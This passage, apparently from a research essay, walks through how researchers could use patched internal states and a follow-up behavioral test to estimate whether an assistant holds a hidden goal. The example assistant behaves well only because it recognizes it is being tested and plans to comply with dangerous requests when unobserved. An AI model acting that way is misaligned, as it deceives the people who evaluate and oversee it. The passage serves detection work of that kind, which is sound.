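Another reply compares internal readings to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes act on an abnormal recording even when the patient has no outward symptoms, because they know from earlier cases what such patterns indicate. Similarly, if researchers establish a strong link between a reading and misbehavior in weaker models, decision-makers might later trust the reading in more capable ones. This is the calibration argument again, so it also depends on the link holding in the more capable models. It also assumes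 that decision-makers want to know the answer, since an abstract reading is easier to dismiss than a harmful action.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. A 50% probability of a hidden goal would easily justify a few more weeks of testing, even if it didn't persuade a skeptical regulator to ban the model.

### One claim about a goal, step by step

Consider again the assistant that refuses dangerous requests, perhaps only because it recognizes that it is in a test. The claim is that it intends to comply once nobody is checking. A researcher could investigate this as follows:

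| Step | What the researcher does | Where behavior enters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the starting probability | Uses 10%, based on similar models | The behavior of those models |
| Choose the sender | Finds an early state that distinguishes test-like from ordinary conversations with the same requests | Nowhere, since the label comes from inputs |
| Choose and label the receiver | Trains some copies of the assistant to have the goal and others not to, and finds a later state that separates them | The copies' behavior, which the training rewarded and the researcher checked |
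| Set the threshold | Repeats the patch on new copies and picks a cutoff with 90% hits and 10% false alarms | The known goals of those copies |
| Intervene | In the original assistant, replaces the early state during a test with its value from an ordinary conversation, and reads the later state | Nowhere |
| Draw a conclusion | Raises the probability from 10% to 50% after a positive reading | The label and the error rates |
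| Check the conclusion | Looks for a realistic prompt that has the same internal effect without a patch, and sees whether the assistant complies | The assistant's own behavior |

During the intervention, the researcher can stop the run before the assistant produces any output, so the measurement doesn't depend on behavior. Interpreting the measurement still does, because the researcher labeled the later state using copies whose goals they knew.

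The measurement might not support the conclusion. The patch might create an off-distribution state, or training might have changed what the later state means in the copies. The intervention also doesn't establish that this is *the* mechanism behind the refusals, or that the assistant will behave the same way on new kinds of request.

The final check uses the internal result to design a behavioral test. Suppose half of the models with the hidden goal would comply with the realistic prompt, compared with 1% of models without it, and that this test's errors are independent of the internal reading's. If the assistant complies, the probability that it has the goal rises from 50% to about 98%. Without the internal reading, the same result would have raised that probability from 10% to 85%, so the behavioral evidence is strong on its own.

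The reading makes more difference if the assistant refuses. The probability then falls to 34%, compared with 5% for a researcher with only the behavioral test. If the reading's error rates had worsened to 60% and 40%, the probability after a refusal would be about 8%, close to the 5% from the behavioral test alone.
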